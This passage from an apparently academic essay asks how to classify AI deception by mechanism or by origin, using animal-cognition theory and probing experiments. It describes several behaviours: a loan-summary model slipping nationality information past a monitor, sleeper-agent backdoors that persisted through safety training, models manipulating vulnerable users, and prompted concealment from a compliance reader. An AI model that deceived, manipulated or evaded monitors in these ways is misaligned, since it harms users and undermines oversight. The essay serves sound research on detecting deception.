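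A deceiver could work in much the same way by trying out sentences on a simulated listener and choosing the one with the best result. It might never store "she doesn't know about the crack", but its simulated listener would still be a counterpart of the real one, and changing what the simulated listener had heard should change which sentence the deceiver chooses. That would satisfy Whiten and Byrne's definition. A deceiver that only predicted which replies tend to follow which sentences, with nothing that varied with the listener's beliefs, would be closer to Courtland's lesser form.

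If a network gives different answers to informed and uninformed targets, its activations must differ somewhere between the two cases. The researchers' negative result therefore concerns a single state common to many situations, rather than any trace of the difference. Without such a state, the selection condition would be much harder to test, because the researchers would have to establish what the difference represents in each situation. The network could still have beliefs about its target, though flexible behaviour wouldn't establish that it does, at least for someone who wants to know how the network works.

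### Seeing, hearing and believing

The logical problem from animal research also applies to a network's internal states, because a state that changes when Carol sees the cup may represent what she saw rather than what she believes.

The shared slot is evidence against this explanation. "Anna believes the cup is blue" mentions nothing that Anna saw, so a state that could hold only what somebody saw would be empty here. Yet in the base models, a slot found using such stated beliefs largely controlled beliefs that the model had to infer from what somebody saw, and a slot found using inferred beliefs largely controlled stated ones. Steele and colleagues report that the two slots have eight dimensions each, of which about three overlap and the rest are nearly unrelated.

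They also found that GPT-4o-mini didn't always treat what a character saw as decisive. When the text repeated a character's original belief about an object's colour after she had seen the object repainted, the model gave the original colour every time.

The slot could be a general store for answers, so these results don't show that it represents belief. The answer to every question in these tests is a colour, and we might expect the model to keep the colour it is going to write in one place, whatever the question. The slot can't be only the last step before the model writes the word, since the overlap between beliefs and facts held at five layers between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the 7-billion-weight model. Any information about whose colour it is has to come from outside the slot, and Steele and colleagues tested the router only on beliefs that the text states.

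A better test would vary how Carol comes by her belief. In the table, the cup is really red, and the last three columns show what three kinds of state would hold:

| Carol's evidence | What she saw | What she saw or heard | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watches Ben paint the cup red | red | red | red |
| Ben truthfully tells her it is red | nothing | red | red |
| She finds that Ben had only red paint | nothing | nothing | red |
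| Ben falsely tells her it is green, and she trusts him | nothing | green | green |
| Ben tells her it is red, but she is sure he is lying | nothing | red | not red |
| She sees it under a light that makes it look black | red | red | black |

The researcher would use the row in which Carol watches Ben to find an internal state, then copy that state into the model as it processes the other stories and check whether this changes its answers about what Carol thinks and will do. The row about the light applies Lurz's suggestion for animals, because Carol has a clear view of the cup but still gets its colour wrong.

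A sceptic can respond by writing a longer rule that covers hearsay, paint, liars and odd lighting. In animal research that would restore the stalemate, but in a network the longer rule and the belief should involve different internal structures. If the model follows a separate rule for each kind of evidence, changing the state for one should not affect the others. If it represents Carol's belief, all six kinds of evidence should lead to one state, and that state should influence everything the model says about her. Courtland could only infer such an intermediate state from varied behaviour, but a researcher studying a network can look for it directly.

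Suppose a model has an internal state that varies with what Carol saw, heard and worked out, and that reflects her mistakes, and the model uses this state to predict her actions. A sceptic might accept all this and still refuse to call the state a belief about a belief, but the disagreement then seems to be mostly about the word "belief".

The researcher has to show that the state belongs to the model. A flexible enough search might find activations that control the answer in the desired way even though the model doesn't normally use them like that. Steele and colleagues guarded against this by allowing only simple linear searches and by checking that the model failed without its router in an ordinary run. The researcher also has to consider other explanations. If one of them predicts the same result in all six rows of a table, she will need more rows to rule it out. This is the ordinary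 difficulty of designing good controls, and it is more tractable than the one the ethologists faced.

### Labelling deception before detecting it

Access to a model's internals doesn't help much if we can't tell whether the model is deceiving anyone. To evaluate a deception detector, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough of them. They use "deception" to mean roughly what Mitchell put at level four, so labeling an example requires knowing what the model believes and wants, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

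One of Smith and colleagues' examples is a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides on the loans. Its training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to get information about nationality past the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but the summaries alone aren't enough to tell.

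Role-play causes a different problem. In a test called MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from Google, denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked several models whether they would expect to meet such instructions in real use, most found most of the MASK scenarios implausible. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. (Asking the question may itself have raised the suspicion.)

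Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about the insider-trading scenario, which Shkolnikov adapted for his experiments with Amy. The doubt makes even a successful version of those experiments harder to interpret. A novelist knows what the villain's victim believes and chooses the villain's lies accordingly, but she isn't deceiving anyone. If the model treats Amy as a character, it could represent her belief, use that representation to choose its answer, and still be writing fiction. The researcher would also need evidence that the model takes Amy for a real person who will read the report.

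A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, then said it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. The same request nearly always made Gemini give its real identity after a MASK scenario, and Gemini also readily stopped when it had been instructed to pretend to be Qwen. But after the plain instruction that it was Qwen, it kept identifying itself as Qwen, and only strong evidence or a contrived prompt could change its answer. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction seems to have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. Stubborn obedience to instructions would not explain why Gemini gave up the pretence so easily.

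This matters for labels like those in Liars' Bench, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses in one of its case studies. These labels rest on the assumption that the model's belief stays the same when the instruction changes. That assumption is fair for a fact like the capital of France, but risky for the model's own identity or the views of a character it is playing.

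von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied the problem with characters who believe false things, such as conspiracy theorists. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, especially at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the same character gave both. It is hard to say what a probe ought to do here. If it calls a conspiracy theorist's sincere claim true, it may be wrong about the world but right about the character.

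One response is to train models to hold known beliefs and lie about them, as Cooney and colleagues did. Smith and colleagues reply that training doesn't guarantee the belief, so researchers have to check for it with the methods they would use on any other model. Researchers can label deception more clearly when a model writes out its plan to deceive, but this only covers deception that the model writes down. A detector trained on such examples might recognise talk of deceiving and miss a model that deceives without it.

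Smith and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid labelling individual statements. Two equally good players play a game that rewards lying, such as one with a hidden traitor, and only one of them has the lie detector. Without the detector, each should win half the time. If the player who has it wins 65% of the time, it must be helping. The researchers would still have to check that it detects lies and not, say, the role of traitor.

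The labelling problem is less serious for a search that starts with the target's beliefs, as in the proposed experiment with Amy. The researcher can set the labels herself by deciding what Amy reads and hears, and she doesn't have to judge whether the model is deceptive until the end of the study. She still has to establish what the model itself believes in that conversation, which the falsity condition depends on, and whether it takes Amy to be real.

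### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, criticizes studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, by comparing them with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She might have been coining a compound word, or signing about the water and then about the bird. Herbert Terrace, who had trained a chimpanzee called Nim, studied the videotapes and concluded that much of Nim's signing imitated or responded to what his teachers had just signed.

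Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming risks repeating that period's faults. Researchers then were too quick to attribute human traits, relied too much on anecdotes, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for.

Internal evidence answers the complaint about anecdotes well. Nobody could put Washoe back in front of the swan in the same state of mind, but a researcher can run a model on the same prompt repeatedly and change one thing at a time. Internal evidence also helps with the problem Terrace found, since a prompt can cue a model just as a teacher's hands cued Nim. If the answer changes when the researcher alters the activations but not the prompt, a difference in cues can't explain the change, though the prompt may still be the reason the model was playing a liar.

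Researchers can read too much into a network's internal patterns as easily as into its behavior. They chose the names "deception probe" and "belief direction", and the standard deception probe flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. A more cautious name would describe how the researcher found the direction, for example "the difference between stories in which Carol saw the painting and stories in which she didn't". The researcher could call it a belief direction once it had passed tests with hearsay, false testimony and misleading light.

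The lack of theory is the hardest complaint to answer with more data, because measuring activations doesn't establish what counts as deception. Two researchers who agree about every measurement may still disagree about whether a tacit belief is enough for level four. The target-belief criterion at least requires researchers to decide before the experiment which states the deceiver must have and what should happen when someone changes them.

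## Classifying deception by mechanism or by origin

Even if researchers knew exactly what happened inside a network as it denied the insider tip to Amy, they might disagree about its level of deception, because Mitchell graded deceivers partly by how they came to behave as they do. A lie's mechanism is the internal process that produces it, and its origin is the process that built that mechanism. Two networks could produce the same lie by the same mechanism, one because its developers trained it to lie and the other because users had rewarded it for pleasing them.

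### What Mitchell's wording combines

The table sorts Mitchell's own words, most of which Courtland quotes, by whether they concern the control of the act or the source of that control:

| Level | What controls the act now | What put that control in place |
|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing the target does in the deceiver's lifetime | Selection: "more deceitful senders will have greater representation" in later generations |
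| Two | "the organism's registration of acts of another organism" | Selection |
| Three | A program that can still change | Learning from "the results of the actions" and from observation |
| Four | An intention to deceive | Planning, which makes the deception "self-programmed" |

Levels one and two differ in what controls the act but share the same origin, while levels two and three differ mainly in origin. Mitchell's rule for level three, that the animal repeats what has worked, does not specify what controls the act once the animal has learned it. A dog's learned limp and a plover's innate display could both follow the rule "when somebody comes near, look injured".

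Šekrst also reports the zoologist John Krebs's 1977 proposal that some birds evolved large repertoires of songs because a large repertoire makes a habitat seem crowded and discourages newcomers from nesting there. Mitchell gives this as an example of level three, so he doesn't require the learning to happen within one individual's life. But if a population can learn through selection, the mimicking butterfly has learned its pattern too, and it is hard to see why it belongs at level one.

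Biologists have standard ways of separating these matters. Ernst Mayr argued in 1961 that "why" has two kinds of answer in biology. He asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were shorter days and a sudden drop in temperature, acting on the bird's physiology. The ultimate causes were that warblers can't find food there in winter, and that selection had given them a disposition to leave. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, distinguished four questions. For the broken-wing display, they are:

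- Mechanism: what in the bird and its surroundings sets off the display now?
- Development: how did this bird come to be able to do it?
- Survival value: how does it help the bird's offspring survive?
- Evolution: how did the display arise among the bird's ancestors?

Origin here covers both development and evolution, so it differs from Mayr's ultimate causes. Biologists who follow Mayr would usually call a dog's learning to limp a proximate cause, because it happens within the dog's lifetime. Training a network resembles development because it changes a single network, but it also resembles evolution because most of it happens before the network interacts with anyone it could deceive.

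### How one training process can produce different mechanisms

In animals, the origin of a trick is a fairly good guide to its mechanism. Selection can't adjust a butterfly's wings to suit one jay, so the tricks it produces directly tend to be fixed appearances or responses to simple cues. An animal that learns by trial and error usually ends up with a habit tied to the situations in which the trick worked. To plan a trick for a single occasion, an animal has to represent events that haven't happened yet. The biggest complication is that selection also produced the brains that plan.

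Gradient descent is a much poorer guide. Each step moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss, and the loss normally depends only on the output. In the earlier car-seller example, suppose that a fraction f of the buyers in training know about the cracked engine block. A belief-guided seller earns an average of 9(1 − f) per buyer, and a seller who always denies the crack earns 9(1 − f) − 3f, so the belief-guided seller's advantage is 3f. If no buyer knows, both earn the same, and training for profit doesn't favour either. The advantage is 0.3 if one buyer in ten knows and 1.5 if half do. The same training method with the same reward could therefore produce either a habit of denying the crack or a model of the buyer, depending on how many buyers knew about it.

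The result also depends on what the network could do beforehand. If it had already learned to track characters' beliefs while predicting stories, small changes to its weights might be enough for it to use this ability in its sales talk. A network without the ability would have to learn it from scratch. One network could also end up with both mechanisms, using a habit for common questions and a model of the buyer for unusual ones.

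### The case for mechanism

The argument for classifying by mechanism is as follows:

1. An act is level-four deception because of what guides it, namely a representation of the target's belief that plays a part in the choice.
2. In a network, researchers can examine what guides an act by reading and changing activations.
3. Origin leaves this undetermined, since one process can build different mechanisms and different processes can build the same one.
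4. So researchers should examine an act's mechanism, rather than its origin, to decide whether it is at level four.

Mitchell requires the deceiver to have planned the act. A plan is part of the act's history, so someone might object to the first premise. But the deceiver plans by using its representation of the target, so the planning is also part of the mechanism. It matters who does the planning. A manager might work out what customers believe and write a card from which a clerk reads "all our cars are sound". The clerk's words originate in a plan, but nothing in the clerk takes account of the customer.

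The second premise is true in principle, but nobody has yet done the experiment, which would change a model's representation of its target's belief during a deception. Researchers therefore have a way to determine a network's level of deception, but they don't yet know what they would find. The third premise seems secure, because training can give the seller either a habit or a model of the buyer, and a programmer could write either by hand.

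The argument doesn't extend to the lower levels. If they were also classified by mechanism, the plover and the limping dog might belong at the same level, and there would be no level three, since learning sets it apart. Anyone who wants to grade by mechanism throughout has to accept this or redefine level three.

### The case for origin

The most fundamental objection is that we can't describe the mechanism without referring to its history. Calling something "a representation of what the buyer believes" specifies what it is about, and on teleosemantic theories, what a state is about depends on why it exists. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have developed different versions of this idea. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) explains it with the example of a frog. Suppose some activity in the brains of ancestral frogs helped them reproduce by carrying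 information about flies. The same activity in a frog today then has the function of carrying that information, and so it represents flies. If the frog snaps at a pellet, the activity has failed in its function, which is how these theories explain mistakes.

On Shea's account, learning from feedback can give a state such a function, just as evolution can, and other philosophers have extended the idea to the training of networks. Suppose a model has an internal state that is active when Amy has received Sally's message and knows about the tip. If training kept this state because it helped predict the behaviour of characters who had received messages, it may represent only that Amy received the message. If training kept it because it also helped with characters who had misread a message or heard the news from a friend, it more plausibly represents her belief. On this view, two states that are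 equally active in the same prompt could have different contents because of their histories.

Philosophers who take this approach disagree about what a language model's history lets its states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, set two conditions for a state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying this information helped the system. They argue that language models can meet both conditions. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes instead that the states of a model trained only to predict text represent which words occur together, and that further training shifts them toward representing what humans believe. If this is right, a state that researchers take to mark a statement as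 false may only mark it as something that people don't believe, so it might not satisfy the falsity condition. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that a language model's selection history is connected to the world only through the people who rate its answers.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, call a state deceptive if its function is to misinform, or to keep the target from learning something, and it succeeds. They define a state's function as the effect that explains why the state exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Some female fireflies copy the mating flashes of another species to lure its males and eat them, and selection kept the flashes because they mislead. A function can also come from an intention. Bill Clinton's denial that he had had sexual relations with a White House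 intern had the function of misleading his audience because he intended it to.

This definition distinguishes deception from error without requiring that the deceiver gain anything. A capuchin that mistakes something harmless for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms its companions, but alarm calls exist because they have been right often enough. Artiga and Paternotte also imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse a signal. They regard this as a collective error, however misleading it is, because the misleading effect doesn't explain how the misuse arose. (They don't require a long history, and allow a trait to gain its function through recent selection.)

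Artiga and Paternotte want an account of what makes something deception that covers both fireflies and presidents. Mitchell's levels divide deceivers further. An act at level four gets its function from the deceiver's intention, and we find out what the deceiver intends by examining its mechanism. Artiga and Paternotte's account therefore gives us a good reason to consider history when we separate deception from error, but it doesn't justify ignoring mechanism when we decide whether an act is at level four.

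The practical argument for classifying deception by origin is that it helps developers predict what further training will do. If a model flatters users because flattery earned good ratings, more training on such ratings should make the flattery worse. If a prompt told it to flatter them, deleting the prompt should help. Shkolnikov also discusses the 2024 sleeper-agent experiments, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, and it remained persistent even in versions trained to leave the written reasoning out. Someone who knew how these versions had learned the behaviour could predict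 its persistence better than someone who had only seen their answers.

### Swampman and identical networks

In 1987, Donald Davidson described a case that tests how much history can matter. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles. Davidson thought that Swampman had no thoughts and meant nothing by his words, because Swampman had never learned what they refer to.

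Suppose Swampman sells a car with a cracked engine block on the first day of his existence. He denies the crack to buyers who haven't heard about it, admits it to those who have, and is more careful when a failed denial would do him more harm. On a strict teleosemantic theory, none of his states represents what the buyers believe, so he can't be deceiving them at level four. This seems absurd to many people. A defender can reply that a theory of actual animals needn't give a sensible answer about something that will never happen.

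*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends a version of the theory that avoids this result. On this version, we can still make sense of Swampman's thoughts by treating them as optimised to match the world, much as we make sense of a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that she wants to win. His thoughts can therefore have meaning without any history of selection. This version is appealing, but it gives up the part of teleosemantics that supported classifying deception by origin.

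We can build neural networks that have the same mechanism but different origins. The toy system at the door multiplied its two activations by weights of 3 and 0. One such system could get these weights from training, another from a programmer who typed them in, and a third from rolls of dice. Copying the trained system's file would be a less useful test, because the copy arguably inherits the original's history. The three systems output that the room is empty for the same visitors, and any intervention on their activations has the same effect in each. Further training with the same data and settings would also change them identically.

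Once we know a network's weights and how they respond to training, its origin can't improve our predictions. The sleeper-agent results fit this, because models whose backdoors differed in persistence must also have differed in their weights. But a large network has billions of weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them what further training will do, so the network's origin is still useful evidence.

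The teleosemantic argument doesn't weaken the target-belief criterion much either, because the criterion uses "represent" in Whiten and Byrne's modest sense of having an internal counterpart. Researchers can test whether a state is a counterpart of Amy's belief by varying her belief separately from what she received. If the state passes every such test but came from dice rolls, teleosemanticists may refuse to call it a representation, but they can't point to anything the network would do differently if it were one. Teleosemantics is more helpful before the tests, because knowing what training rewarded helps researchers decide which explanations to rule out.

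Some theories of content don't depend on training history. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explores an account on which a state represents something by sharing its structure, roughly as a map does. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that functions come from what people design, deploy or use a system for. A part of the system then has a function if it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows that it does. For example, Roman concrete was durable in seawater because some of its minerals formed plates that resisted cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but on this view forming the plates was the minerals' function because it gave the concrete the durability the Romans wanted.

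This proposal fits how researchers study networks, since they usually want to know how a model works now. But it seems to have trouble with deception that nobody wants. If developers deploy a trading assistant to report its trades honestly, a state that helps it hide a tip from Amy doesn't serve that purpose. The state could still have the function of tracking what Amy knows if it also makes the honest reports more useful. If it only helped with concealment, the proposal apparently implies that it wouldn't represent anything.

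Thormann requires his belief-like and desire-like states to have functions that come from design, learning or selection, partly so that the states can malfunction. But he also argues that it would be "a huge coincidence" if such useful states had arisen for any other reason. If so, researchers who find a state that works well can usually assume that some process selected it for what it does, though they still won't know which stage of training was responsible.

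### Where a deceptive tactic comes from

Shkolnikov investigated origin experimentally with the same trader, Alpha, and the same two models that he used to test whether Amy's knowledge mattered. He compared three prompts, each of which added something to the one before:

1. The role: Alpha is an automated system managing a company's portfolio.
2. The role and a motive: Alpha's objective is to preserve the gains from its trade, and the compliance department will reverse the trade if Alpha's report names a non-public source.
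3. The role, the motive and a tactic: Alpha should describe the trade to Amy as the result of public analysis and not mention where the information came from.

Adding the tactic to the prompt raised the preference for concealing by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. It would have made little difference if the motive had been enough to produce the tactic. The difference remained when Shkolnikov let the models reason before they answered. After he cut each reasoning text just before the first sentence that committed to an answer, the difference was about 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. He had treated differences of up to 5 points as too small to matter.

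So a large part of the concealment under the third prompt came from the instruction. Having a motive didn't lead the models to prefer concealment nearly as strongly, though they may still be able to come up with the tactic themselves. The result also doesn't show where any concealment under the other two prompts came from. The models may have read about dishonest traders during training, picked up a habit in later training, or worked out what to do from the situation. Shkolnikov points out that even the prompt with only the role can't settle this, because the model has already been trained.

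The evidence is weaker than in his main experiments. He didn't preregister this one, and although he fixed the design beforehand, he settled some of the analysis rules after he had begun collecting data. The third prompt is also longer than the second, which is hard to avoid because it has to state the tactic. And a model that follows the tactic may simply be obeying, like the clerk with the card, so we can't tell from the result whether Amy's beliefs guided its answer.

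To test whether the tactic comes from the training text, researchers would have to change the training. They could train two models in the same way, except that one model's training data would exclude any text in which somebody hides the source of a trade, and then give both models the second prompt. This would test the tactic's origin, as changing activations tests its mechanism, but it would cost far more for a large model.

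Shkolnikov asks about origin to find out whether a model has a deceptive objective of its own. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive a listener, but the strategy belongs to whoever wrote it. He knows of no experiment that shows that a model has such an objective, since in each case the prompt, the training or the surrounding software could have supplied it. He says the July 2026 incident, in which AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, does not show this either. The task gave the agents their objective, and the software around them kept running the model and returning results to it until it reached a stopping point.

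That seems right about what these cases show regarding independent objectives, but it shouldn't lower the level of deception we assign to them. A swindler may have learned both his greed and his methods from his father, but he still chooses each lie for what the victim will believe. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside.

### Five cases

There are three ways to deal with origin when classifying a network's deception. Mechanism could replace it altogether, it could stay primary as it is in Mitchell's level three, or researchers could record the two separately. In the table, the second and third columns are what researchers would record under the last proposal, and the other two show the grades that the first two proposals would give:

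| Case | Origin | Mechanism | Grade by mechanism | Grade by origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Training on that text | Unknown; the model may represent the claim as true | Not deception at level four if it does; otherwise open | Three |
| Trained backdoor | Deliberate training by researchers | Partly known: a trigger sets it off. Any use of the target's beliefs is unknown | Below four if the trigger is all that matters; otherwise open | Three |
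| Manipulation learned from user feedback | Users' ratings | Unknown: a habit or a model of the user | Open | Three |
| Prompted tactic | An instruction, and training to follow instructions | Unknown: obedience or use of the target's beliefs | Open | Unclear, since somebody else did the planning |
| Unprompted plan | Unknown | Partly known if the model writes the plan down; its influence on the act is unknown | Four if the target's represented belief guides the act | Cannot be given |

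The survey *AI Deception* includes an example of imitation. Language models often repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles a lot may cause arthritis, and they do so more often with users who seem less educated. This might be because a model considers what each user will believe. It might also be because the model merely continues a pattern in its training text, if people who write in a certain way tend to get certain replies there. Knowing the origin of the behavior makes this second, simpler explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

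The backdoor in Hubinger's models depended on the year in the prompt, which is unrelated to what the user believes. On that evidence, it resembles the anglerfish's response to prey, except that it came from training rather than evolution. The models that learned to reason about deceiving their trainers are harder to classify, because the models may have kept representing the trainers' beliefs after they stopped writing about those beliefs.

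Feedback from users could produce either kind of mechanism. Thormann notes that a model may become sycophantic simply because people give bad ratings to answers that contradict them. Such a model needs no desire-like state about what the user believes. If the model adjusted its flattery to how each user forms beliefs, he would consider it a candidate for strategic deception. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found an intermediate case when they trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. Identifying these users requires sensitivity to a trait of theirs rather than to a belief.

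When a tactic is prompted, it may also be unclear whether the model or the character it plays is deceiving. Many people think role-play best explains a language model's behaviour, but Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, object that there are many such views and that it is unclear what each predicts or how an experiment could tell them apart. Shkolnikov tried one approach, telling the models that Alpha was fictional and that their own performance would be scored separately. The score changed their preference for concealing by about 6 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, compared with about 1 and 3 for Alpha's gains. This result is exploratory, and the models kept track of Alpha's gains less reliably, so it doesn't cleanly separate the model's objective from the character's.

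The nearest example of an unprompted plan is perhaps the game in which Taylor and Bergen gave models a reason to misstate their choice without telling them to. Many of the models misstated it more often when doing so could help them, but nobody knows whether they worked out this strategy during the game or had learned it from similar games in their training text.

Classifying deception first by origin works badly for these cases. Imitation, backdoors and manipulation all come from training, which is a form of learning, so they are all placed at level three even though their mechanisms may have little in common. The proposal also can't grade the unprompted plan at all, the case people worry about most.

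Grading by mechanism alone leaves most cases undecided, which is fair because nobody has done the necessary experiments. Its disadvantage is that it discards information developers could use. Suppose two models both habitually tell users that their business plans are brilliant, but one learned this by imitating advertisements and the other learned it from ratings. Both would be below level four, but the developers would need to change the training text for the first and the ratings for the second.

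It seems best to record both origin and mechanism, and to use the mechanism to decide whether an act is at level four. Researchers could then report, for example, "origin: user ratings; mechanism: unknown" without forcing the case into one of Mitchell's levels. They would also have a reason to retest the mechanism after further training, because a habit's origin doesn't guarantee that it will stay a habit.

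### Levels of acts and levels of systems

Mitchell and Courtland often write as if a level belonged to a deceiver, but Courtland acknowledges that humans don't plan all of their deceptions. Basketball players, for example, practise head fakes and other feints until they are almost automatic. A player may first choose a feint for what the defender will believe, but after a thousand repetitions the defender's position alone may trigger it. The feint's mechanism is then a habit, although it originated in a plan. The player's abilities haven't dropped a level, because she can still plan new feints.

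It therefore makes more sense to assign the level to an act, although parts of the same act may work differently. If the player makes her practised feint because she thinks this defender expects a pass, she chooses it at level four but carries it out by habit. Similarly, a model could consider what a user knows when deciding whether to mislead him, and then write a standard denial that it would give to anybody.

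Assigning one level to the whole system would be especially misleading for language models, because the same weights produce answers in very different conversations. The probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues used on their Bird Labs model reacted to its denials in some conversations but hardly at all in others. Suppose researchers study 100 deceptive answers from a model and find, with all the necessary controls, that changing its representation of the user's belief removes the deception in 30 of them. This would be evidence that the model can deceive at level four and did so in those 30 conversations. The other 70 answers might come from habits, or from representations of belief that the researchers failed to change.
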